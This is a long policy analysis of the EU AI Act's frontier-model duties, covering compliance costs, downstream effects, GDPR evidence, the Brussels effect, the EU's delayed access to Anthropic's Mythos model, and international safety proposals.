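Europeans have waited longer than Americans for some AI products. According to The App Association, a trade body for app developers, Apple and Google announced that several AI features would not be available to EU customers at launch. The companies were concerned about the Digital Markets Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Repealing Article 55 of the AI Act would not remove either concern.

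Companies that dislike a law have an interest in blaming it for a delay, and outsiders can rarely tell whether the product was ready. But customers still had to wait, and the law is a plausible cause of delay for features that read people's messages or connect closely to a phone's operating system.

The AI Act can also cause delays, mainly through its high-risk rules. Soeder said managers at Tiplu feared further delays to their medical products because the Act would add to the already enormous effort of complying with medical-device law. The AI Omnibus has since given them more time.

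The frontier rules could delay a model because the Code of Practice requires developers to finish their risk assessment before release. One late model can hold up thousands of European companies that want to build on it. The delay is short if the developer already tests its models thoroughly before releasing them anywhere, but it may last months if the developer normally releases first and tests later. If the tests find a serious danger, the rules are meant to delay the release.

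### What the frontier duties cost

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* tried to estimate the cost of regulating model developers. The organisation published it in December 2023, just before the final negotiations on the Act, and used it to argue for stricter rules, so the organisation had a reason to prefer a low estimate. The analysis was based on Parliament's draft Article 28b, the toughest text then under discussion.

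The analysis estimates that compliance would cost 1.34% of the investment in a model trained with 10^24 operations, which it puts at about €61 million. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, at almost €2 billion, the share falls to 0.07%. It falls because the costs hardly grow with the model:

- **Internal testing** takes five extra people three months for the smallest model, at San Francisco salaries, and costs €362,500. Each tenfold increase in computing power makes the work a third longer.
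- **Outside evaluation** costs between about €101,000 and €410,000, on the assumption that the model fails the first time and needs a second round.
- **Documentation and quality management** cost €360,000 for a model of any size, a figure adapted from the Commission's estimates for high-risk systems.

The percentages look smaller than they should because The Future Society included the full price of the training chips in each model's cost, though a developer can reuse those chips for the next model. Hardware makes up €413 million of the €457 million total for GPT-4. If only a third of that hardware cost were counted, compliance would rise from 0.22% to about 0.6% of the total, which is still low.

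The analysis's omissions are more important. It counts no additional spending on protecting a model from theft or tracking incidents, both of which Article 55 requires, and it could not account for the Code of Practice, which did not yet exist. It also excludes the cost of acting on the results. A developer that discovers its model can help build a weapon has to fix the model, restrict it or give up the release.

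The estimates below are for a developer that spends €100 million on training a model just above the threshold for systemic risk. The low estimate uses The Future Society's amounts for a model trained with 10^25 operations. The high estimate uses the same average salary, about €290,000 a year, but assumes a much larger team. The staff numbers in the high estimate are illustrative.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
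|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | €0.48 million (5 people for 4 months) | €5.8 million (20 people for a year) |
| Outside evaluation | €0.14 million | €1.64 million (four times the highest price) |
| Documentation and quality management | €0.36 million | €0.72 million (twice the estimate) |
| Additional security | Not counted | €4.35 million (15 people for a year) |
| Total | €0.98 million | €12.5 million |
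| Share of training cost | About 1% | About 12.5% |

The duties would hardly influence whether anybody trains the model if they cost 1% of the investment, but at 12.5% they might. A competitor with a €2 billion model would barely notice the same €12.5 million, which is about 0.6% of its investment. The argument about fixed costs therefore applies to frontier models too, though it is an argument for protecting a handful of European challengers such as Mistral, not small business in general.

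Any careful developer would pay for much of this work without a law, so the rules add less to its costs than the high estimate. For example, a thief who copied its model would get €100 million worth of training for free, which gives the developer a strong reason to hire security engineers anyway. The rules add the most cost for developers that would otherwise skip the work.

Delay could cost the developer more than staffing. Suppose it expects the model to bring in €5 million a month until a newer model replaces it on a fixed date. If four months of testing delay the release by four months, the developer loses €20 million in sales. If the tests run alongside training and delay the release by two weeks, it loses about €2.5 million. Quick answers from the AI Office and enough qualified evaluators may therefore help a European challenger more than a shorter list of duties would.

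#### A smaller developer

A developer whose model poses no systemic risk has only the baseline duties that apply to every general-purpose model. It doesn't have to carry out the model evaluations, incident reporting or security measures that Article 55 requires.

The Commission once estimated that technical documentation for a high-risk system would cost €20,000 to €30,000. If a general-purpose model costs about the same to document, a developer investing €10 million in a model would spend 0.2% to 0.3% of that on documentation. The work on copyright and the summary of training content would add to this.

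The rules become difficult for a growing company when its next model crosses the computing threshold, because the cost of compliance rises from tens of thousands of euros to at least a million. Some companies might keep a model just below the threshold to avoid that cost. Others will cross it without being anywhere near the frontier, because computing power keeps getting cheaper. This is a good argument for the Commission's review of the threshold, and defenders of the rules can accept it without giving up any of the duties in Article 55.

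#### Larger figures

The higher estimates in the debate measure different costs. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates for compliance with the Act in general of up to €400,000 for some systems and models, and of as much as 17% on top of development costs. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, projects that small companies will pay roughly €200,000 a year to apply the Act's technical standards, which concern high-risk systems.

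The *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*, published by the European Round Table for Industry, a group of leaders of large companies, gives the largest figure. It mentions estimates that regulatory compliance costs around €500 billion a year, but that covers regulation of every kind. If 15 developers each released two models a year, the frontier duties would cost €375 million at the high estimate. That is less than a tenth of 1% of the €500 billion, and American companies would pay most of it.

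The German AI Association cites projected savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 as proof that the burden on start-ups is heavy. In its working paper on the AI Omnibus, the Commission estimated less than a tenth of that, so the larger figure probably covers its whole package of digital reforms.

### Do the rules spare downstream companies?

Defenders of the frontier rules also make a second economic argument: if the law puts the duties on the few companies that make the most capable models, it spares the many more that build products on them.

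The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* made this case while the Act was still under negotiation. Small firms usually use a large model through an API, which sends their requests to the developer's servers and returns the answers. They never see the training data, so they cannot check its quality. They also cannot write full technical documentation for a model that somebody else controls, or make it robust. If the law required this of them, compliance would be expensive at best and impossible at worst. The Alliance added that the few developers able to do the work were not European.

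The Alliance used the same argument against the French, German and Italian plan for self-regulation in 2023, as DW reported. Teichmann (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from legal principles. He argues that duties should depend on control, foreseeability, benefit and capability, so those who design and train a model should carry the model-level duties on transparency and safety.

#### What downstream companies learn

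Article 53 of the Act requires developers to tell downstream companies enough about a model's capabilities and limits for them to understand it and meet their own obligations. An annex lists the minimum information, which includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, its architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. Developers may still protect trade secrets.

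This is useful to the Dutch start-up that builds hiring software on an American model. If it learns, for example, that the training data came mostly from American websites, it knows to check how the software treats Dutch qualifications. The start-up does not automatically learn how the model did in the tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons, because the full safety report goes to the AI Office.

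Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from this duty to inform. The exemption helps small developers, but a legal technology firm told Hacker, Kilian and Costas that it has no real insight into how open-source models were trained, which makes compliance in high-risk uses extremely difficult. Open-source models with systemic risk are not exempt, so downstream companies benefit directly when such a model is placed in the higher tier.

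Some gaps will remain however much developers disclose. Jungheinrich, a German forklift maker, called it a chicken-and-egg problem that a developer can't describe every relevant limit of a model without knowing what the customer will use it for. BMW raised the harder case of a company that retrains a model so extensively that it becomes a model provider itself. That company may then owe answers on copyright or cybersecurity that only the original developer can give. Few companies retrain frontier models on that scale, but those that do include the European industrial firms that Brussels most wants to use AI.

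#### Compared with what?

The strength of the downstream argument depends on what the law would look like without the frontier rules. The argument is very strong if the alternative is a law that makes the companies using a model test it. If 500 companies built on one model and each had to pay €100,000 for an outside evaluation, they would spend €50 million on testing the same thing, while the developer could have it done once for far less.

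But nobody has seriously proposed that a maker of hiring software should test for biological weapons. If the EU simply abolished Article 55, most downstream companies would have no new tests to run and no new costs. The duty to share information in Article 53 is mainly what spares them work, and it applies to general-purpose models far below the frontier. Some of the support that defenders of Article 55 draw from the Alliance is therefore support for Article 53.

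Article 55 gives downstream companies a benefit that is harder to measure. They cannot tell whether a supplier protects its model well, but they suffer if an attacker steals or manipulates it, or if the developer has to withdraw it after an accident. A hospital software firm, for example, would rather have someone check the supplier's safeguards before it spends two years building on the model.

#### What small-business bodies want

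The Alliance wants large developers regulated but is less keen on strict enforcement against its own members. It told Hacker, Kilian and Costas that the authorities should enforce the rules only once standards and sandboxes (supervised environments for trying out a product) are fully in place. It later reported that most technical standards were still drafts, according to MLex's *AI Act’s enforcement is behind schedule, European Digital SME Alliance says*. It also warned in a joint letter that rushed discussions of the detailed rules favour large firms.

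These positions serve its members, but they are consistent. A small firm can't inspect a model it rents or follow an unfinished standard.

Other groups that speak for small firms are less enthusiastic. The App Association thought the third draft of the Code of Practice showed progress but still sidelined small companies. It can be hard to know whom such groups represent. According to the Alliance, which competes with them for influence, three MEPs complained to Parliament's president during the negotiations on the Act that large technology companies were using shell organisations that falsely claimed to speak for start-ups.

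### What the GDPR did to apps

Nobody can yet measure the frontier rules' effect on European innovation, so critics point to the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of available apps to the law. The number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect.

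They then modelled the long-run state of the app market with and without the GDPR. In their model, the law reduces both app use and the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third. They conclude that the GDPR caused a substantial loss of innovation, whatever its benefits for privacy.

The GDPR seems to have deterred good apps as well as bad ones. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary from the American research body that issued the study, reports that the number of new apps that went on to become successful fell by more than 40%, almost as much as the 47% fall in new apps overall. If the law had deterred only bad ideas, the number of successful apps should have fallen much less. Many of the apps that disappeared may have had few users or collected data they shouldn't have, and the summary confirms that apps became less intrusive. The researchers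 also surveyed 650 German developers and found that the GDPR had made their work slower and more expensive.

The study's main weakness is that it compares the store before and after the law, without a group of similar apps that the law did not affect. If Google removed old apps or changed its requirements in the same period, for instance, the result would look like an effect of the GDPR. The one-third figure is therefore probably too high, although the survey makes it unlikely that the true effect was zero.

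#### How far this applies to frontier models

The GDPR covers almost anyone who handles personal data, including a student who writes an app. The app may cost a few thousand euros to make and earn less, so a legal bill of the same size can end the project. The frontier rules cover a small number of companies whose models cost tens or hundreds of millions. Even the high estimate of €12.5 million is a smaller share of their investment than the legal bill is of the student's. There is no reason to expect a third of frontier models to disappear, and the study's percentages should not be used in arguments about Article 55. They are more relevant to the high-risk regime, which covers many small firms.

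The study still gives reason for concern about the frontier rules. A regulator sees the harm it prevents but not the projects that companies drop because of its rules. In the app market, thousands of remaining developers could fill some of the gap. But Europe has very few companies that can train an advanced model, so it would lose a large part of its industry if one of them gave up or moved because of the rules.

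The same applies if a large American developer withholds a model from Europe, which would affect every European company that wanted to build on it. This is much less likely than the loss of a small app but would cost far more, and an average over four million apps can't be used to estimate how likely it is.

### Why was Europe already behind?

European technology companies trailed American ones long before the AI Act. Bradford (2024), a law professor at Columbia University, accepts in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* that the gap is real but disputes that regulation is the main reason for it. European companies make up less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest online platforms, against 73% for American ones, and American companies invest six times as much in AI as European ones.

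Bradford offers four other explanations:

- The European market for digital services is still fragmented, so a company that succeeds in one country can't easily expand to the next.
- Capital markets are too small to finance fast-growing firms.
- Bankruptcy laws punish failure, which discourages founders from taking risks.
- Europe does too little to attract skilled immigrants, while American companies have recruited talent from all over the world.

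She therefore advises the EU to complete its single market and reform its investment and immigration rules instead of repealing the laws that protect people's rights, as The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* explains.

The timing supports her argument. Google and Amazon were already giants when the GDPR took effect. In November 2023, before the AI Act became law, DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023) complained that barely 3% of the world's AI unicorns (private companies worth more than $1 billion) came from the EU. The lobby group used this to argue against rules for foundation models, but the Act can explain little of such a large gap, because no company had to follow it yet.

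Her argument is weaker as a guide to the future. Regulation can set European developers back further even if it didn't cause them to fall behind. If they have less capital than their competitors, a fixed cost of a few million euros hurts them more, so the weaknesses she describes make the burden of regulation worse. Her article also concerns digital regulation in general and predates the frontier rules.

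According to a Jotwell review of her article, Europe's problem is less that its rules are strict than that they are complex and differ between member states. By that measure, the frontier rules do rather well. They are demanding, but the whole EU has one text, one Code and one regulator. SAP, Europe's largest software company, told Hacker, Kilian and Costas that if AI needs regulation, it would rather comply with one act than with 27.

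The German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic think tank, reached a similar view in *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* (2026). In December 2025 it took three American state lawmakers, one Republican and two Democrats, to Paris and Brussels to meet officials, researchers and companies. It concluded that regulation was a less immediate barrier than divided capital markets, energy costs, the loss of talent and poor access to computing power and data. It also thought the AI Act could hardly explain Europe's lag when many of the Act's provisions had yet to apply.

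These conclusions come from conversations on a study tour, so they show that others agree with Bradford but add little evidence for her case. Energy and computing power are useful additions to her list because they matter much more for training a large model than for running an online shop. If a European developer pays more for electricity, changing Article 55 would not fix that.

### Do stable rules help investment?

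Both sides say that investors want certainty. According to Out-Law News' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), the business leaders who asked for a two-year pause in July 2025 wrote that it would show investors Europe was serious about simplification and competitiveness. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at the firm that publishes Out-Law News, noted that they did not question the need for a framework and were mainly concerned about legal certainty. Critics of the simplification agenda, however, told the German Marshall Fund's delegation that the Commission's sudden turn from promoting technology rules to undermining them itself created uncertainty and was bad for business.

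Companies' experience with the AI Omnibus gives the critics some support. The German AI Association wanted relief and welcomed the law as a necessary correction, but it objected that the Commission's movable start date for the high-risk duties "introduces new uncertainty" because companies could not plan around it.

Changing the rules can also hurt companies that prepared for them, because postponing the duties rewards those that ignored them. Maria Zerhusen of Empion, a German recruitment technology firm, said that companies that take the Act seriously spend heavily on understanding it, while others ignore it because nobody enforces it yet.

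This does not show that stable rules raise investment, because the evidence comes from interviews, open letters and a study tour rather than records of actual investment. Stability also does not improve a bad rule, since investors can be certain that a law makes a project unprofitable. At most, the argument supports leaving tolerable rules alone and giving long notice of changes.

The text of the frontier rules has been stable since 2024, but it is unclear what words such as "adequate" protection mean and how the AI Office will apply them. Another pause would have left those words just as vague. Anna-Lena Kempf, a colleague of Rauer's, pointed out in 2025 that companies had no court rulings or official decisions to guide them. An investor considering a European developer would probably learn more from the AI Office's first published decision on what counts as a proper test than from another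 round of amendments, even if the decision went against the company concerned.

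## Do strict rules give Europe influence over developers abroad?

The frontier rules might be worth keeping for their effect outside Europe, whatever they do for European companies. Their defenders argue that a large market with firm rules sets the terms on which foreign laboratories operate and gives other legislatures a law to copy. Ursula von der Leyen says the AI Act puts Europe "in the position to shape global efforts" at regulation, according to The New Indian Express. António Costa, who chairs the summits of EU leaders, said after their meeting in Dublin on 13 November 2026 that experience with the Act lets the EU help write international standards, as InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026) reports. The EU has few frontier developers of its own, so on this view it would lose its main way of influencing foreign ones if it dropped the rules.

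### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, the law professor who disputes that regulation explains Europe's technology gap, named this mechanism the Brussels effect. A company may follow an EU rule everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making two, as Apple did when it gave new iPhones a USB-C port worldwide. Other governments may also pass similar laws, sometimes because companies that already comply want their competitors to do the same.

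Bradford's theory has five conditions. The market must be large, the regulator must be able to enforce its rules, and the rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. They must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. Companies must also find it impractical or expensive to treat Europe differently from other markets.

Europe's market is large and its rules for frontier AI are strict, which meets two of the conditions for influence over developers abroad. Its ability to enforce those rules is doubtful while the AI Office has only about 40 safety specialists. A developer can't escape the Act by moving its headquarters, but it can keep a model out of Europe. Some of the Act's duties may also allow a developer to follow one practice in Europe and another elsewhere.

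| What the rules require | Could a developer do it for Europe alone? |
|---|---|
| Testing a model for dangerous capabilities | Hardly, because it usually sells the same model everywhere |
| Protecting the model against theft | No, because a thief needs only one copy |
| Making the model refuse dangerous requests | Yes, though separate versions are a nuisance to maintain |
| Reporting risks and incidents to the AI Office | Yes |
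| Delaying or withdrawing a model | Yes |

The Act should therefore have the most influence on testing and security, which a developer handles once for all its markets. A recall would change much less outside Europe, and it would not fully protect Europeans, since a criminal elsewhere could still use the model to attack a European hospital.

### Have foreign developers changed their practice?

A foreign developer that signs the Code of Practice may not be doing anything new, because the drafters drew on safety frameworks that many companies already had.

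Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* (2026) offers a possible example of European influence. Anthropic, which signed the Code, first released its Mythos model only to vetted partners, and the article notes that EU guidance on reducing systemic risk suggests this kind of staged access. But Anthropic also feared that criminals would use the model to break into computers, so it might well have limited the release even without the Code.

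There is better evidence that the rules make foreign companies give information to a European regulator, since every company that received the AI Office's safety questions in August answered them. The recipients included Chinese developers, and answers from any of them that had not signed the Code would be stronger evidence than answers from signatories. The Commission sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work with the questions, according to TVN24. It has not published the replies, so nobody outside the Commission knows whether the questions led any company to test its models differently.

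Even under European rules, developers make many of the important decisions themselves. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that the Code leaves them to define much of what they disclose. For example, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for dangerous capabilities, it counted a refusal as a success, assuming that the model could have done the task. That choice is cautious, but if another developer made the opposite one, the AI Office would struggle to compare the two models. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a standard list of such choices and make every provider explain its own. Until it does something like this, the laboratories also have some influence over Brussels.

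### Did American states copy the Code?

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, looks similar to the Code's safety chapter. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, also requires safety frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

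The resemblance between the Code and the laws in California and New York has American origins. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's SB 53, had already proposed safety protocols for frontier models in SB 1047 in February 2024, nine months before the first draft of the Code. Newsom vetoed that bill. Both state laws use a threshold of 10^26 operations, which comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and is ten times the EU's. The Commission can evaluate a model itself and order it off the market, but neither state gave its regulator such powers. Hochul presented New York's law as building on California's rather than Europe's.

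A feature distinctive to the EU in Illinois's SB 315, such as the Code's four named risks or its procedure for identifying others, would be a better sign of European influence than a duty to publish a safety framework. That duty would not be evidence of it, because Illinois could have taken it from California or New York.

The Code may still have made such laws easier to pass. Several large American developers had promised in the summer of 2025 to write frameworks for the Commission, so it would have been hard for them to tell California weeks later that writing one was impossible. This influence is plausible, but much weaker than copying.

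### How the EU got access to Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted access because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that 12 American technology companies and 40 other organisations received access. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model and published its findings within about a week of the announcement. Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about the model, though it had not been able to test it.

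The Commission first pointed to its laws. On 7 May its spokesman Thomas Regnier said Anthropic had to be transparent and reduce the risks of its services, according to Report's *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026). The Commission had held four or five meetings with the company by then, but would have no power to demand access to a model until August. The White House was also an obstacle. It had recently rejected Anthropic's plan to give several dozen more organisations access to Mythos, according to TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*, which cites Bloomberg.

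On 31 May Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model. An ENISA spokesperson told Pulcini, in *Cybersicurezza*, that the agency had not used it by the time Anthropic released two successors in June, because the two sides had not agreed on terms. The successors were Fable 5, a general-use model with safeguards, and Mythos 5, which lacked some of those safeguards and was for selected partners.

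On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied, disabling both models for every customer. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government gave no details of its security concern, which apparently involved a way around Fable's safeguards. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

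*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early testers kept the preview version but that ENISA was "cut off". ENISA probably did not have access yet, since it was still negotiating days earlier.

The US government first eased the restrictions on 26 June, when it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). It lifted the export controls on 30 June, according to a company notice quoted by Willison (2026). But Anthropic was still working with Washington on wider access to Mythos 5, and ENISA had to wait until September. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that the agency had the model and was testing it.

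ENISA waited 102 days for access after Anthropic's offer, and the export controls were in force for only 18 of them, so they explain only part of the delay. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) also blames months of wrangling over the type and scope of access, and says that foreign institutions' access remained uncertain after Washington eased its restrictions. ENISA did not get access to the newer Mythos 5.1.

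The case is still evidence against the Brussels effect. The US government shut down two models worldwide in one evening, while the EU needed more than three months to obtain one that the company had already offered. If the US forbids an American company to share a model and the EU demands it, the company will almost certainly obey the US, where it has its headquarters, most of its staff and its largest political risks.

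However, the AI Act had little chance to work here, because the Commission's powers began only on 2 August and belong to the AI Office, not ENISA. After that date, the AI Office could have had a good legal route to Mythos 5. According to the National Law Review article, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, so the AI Office could seek to evaluate that shared model if Anthropic sold Fable 5 in Europe. ENISA got access less than six weeks after the powers began. The powers may have helped, but so may the easing of American restrictions.

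Other developers were more forthcoming. ENISA already had access to OpenAI's most advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to Boursorama's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos, le modèle d'IA le plus puissant* (2026).

Europe has good reason to want both expertise and legal powers. The British institute's early success might suggest that technical skill and good relations matter more than a large market or a strict law. But Anthropic later withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute before the model's release, and an institute that relies on goodwill has no remedy when a company refuses access.

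### The proposals of autumn 2026

After the summer's incidents, European politicians proposed several ways, beyond the AI Act, to influence frontier development. Von der Leyen suggested talks with the main laboratories about pacing it, an idea that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promoted in a September essay. Such talks could start quickly, but companies could leave just as quickly. According to Soares, Alexandra Geese objected in Parliament that technology "cannot be governed by a blog post".

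In the same debate, on 22 October, Axel Voss called for an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with mandatory tests before release and a duty to report incidents. The frontier rules already contain versions of both requirements, so they could serve as a draft for part of an international agreement. Inspectors would find models harder to track than uranium, because a developer can copy a model onto another computer in minutes. Inspectors could more easily monitor the large data centres used to train models.

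Sergey Lagodinsky wanted a "strategic AI restraint treaty" that would bind the United States and China. He proposed building it on the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary scheme that the G7 countries launched in 2023. China is not a G7 member and might not accept rules that began there. Michael McNamara advised Europe to start talking to countries it disagrees with, including China.

Finland and Norway led an initiative for an international monitoring body. In an informal paper in October, Hungary went further and proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. The team would work with developers while a model was in development and assess its risks, and it could slow or stop the work, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026). This would fill a gap in the AI Act, which may not let the Commission act on a dangerous test before release. But most of the laboratories are in the United States,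 so the team could enter them only with American consent. The EU could make inspections a condition of selling in Europe, but developers might then sell there later or not at all.

Arba Kokalari replied that Europe must lead in developing AI if it wants to shape the rules, and an unnamed EU official told AFP that building its own technology would give Europe more influence over safety. The Mythos case supports them, because Anthropic is based in the United States and the US government had the most power over the model. But a leading European AI company would not give the EU control over Anthropic, and a competitive model could take years to build. In the meantime, Europe would still need rules for the American and Chinese models its companies use.

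Finland and Estonia wanted both investment and oversight. Before the Dublin summit, they called for European frontier models, an EU plan for serious AI incidents, and "an independent capacity" to evaluate the most advanced models, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. The leaders discussed both aims, but the firmest plans were for investment. Von der Leyen said "tech sovereignty" would need €500 billion or more, The Brussels Times reports in *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

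| Proposal | Where it stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Talks with laboratories on pacing development (von der Leyen) | No agreed limits on development |
| International monitoring body (Finland and Norway) | Still a proposal |
| Inspectorate modelled on the IAEA (Voss) | No negotiations, though a parliamentary committee backed an agreement inspired by nuclear non-proliferation |
| Binding treaty with the United States and China (Lagodinsky) | No negotiations |
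| EU safety team inside laboratories (Hungary) | Discussion paper only |
| European leadership in AI development (Kokalari) | About €30 billion being raised for seven large computing centres; a plan for the wider funding promised |

EU digital ministers discussed the subject again on 1 December, after Amodei published another essay. The Hungarian minister, Zoltán Tanács, said companies' voluntary promises were not enough and asked the EU to initiate an international agreement. France's minister, Anne Le Hénanff, rejected the idea that AI safety was a matter only for other parts of the world, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*. Germany's Karsten Wildberger instead said Europe had to catch up in developing advanced models, and Poland's Dariusz Standerski asked for more investment, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. EU leaders plan to discuss AI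 again on 5 February 2027.

Any binding agreement needs US support, but President Trump opposes regulating the industry and threatened the EU over its fine against Google. Henna Virkkunen told TVN24 that countries unwilling to regulate AI would soon change their minds because of the danger of serious incidents. They may, but they would then be responding to an accident rather than to European law.

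### Could Europe build a testing industry?

European companies might also sell the outside evaluations that the Code requires. Few organisations can do this work, so European firms could, in principle, become the specialists that developers everywhere hire.

However, the Code creates only a small market for testing. The Future Society estimates that tests cost about €101,000 to €410,000 per model. At those prices, 15 developers that each released two models a year would spend a total of €3 million to €12 million a year. At four times the highest price, they would spend €49 million. That could support several good laboratories, but it is a tiny fraction of the €500 billion von der Leyen wants for technology. Even if 300 models a year needed tests at €410,000 each, the market would be worth only €123 million.

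The EU starts without an obvious lead in evaluating frontier models. Two of the best-known evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, began in California and London. The EU has younger firms such as Giskard in Paris, which tests companies' AI applications, and large certification groups such as Germany's TÜV companies. But certifiers usually check products against written standards, and there are no agreed standards yet for measuring loss of control.

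Public contracts could help. In 2025 the Commission invited bids worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety, including evaluations of cyber and biological risks. This is evidence of demand from a regulator, but not of a growing private market. The Commission also checks evaluators' recent contracts with model providers, which may make it harder for firms that sell to developers to win this work.

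A European evaluator would also depend on access to American models. The US order of June 2026 barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so a similar order could stop a European firm's work overnight. Investors would have to weigh that risk. A public institute like Britain's could survive such an interruption because it doesn't need customers. It would also give Finland and Estonia the independent capacity they asked for, even if it never earned money.
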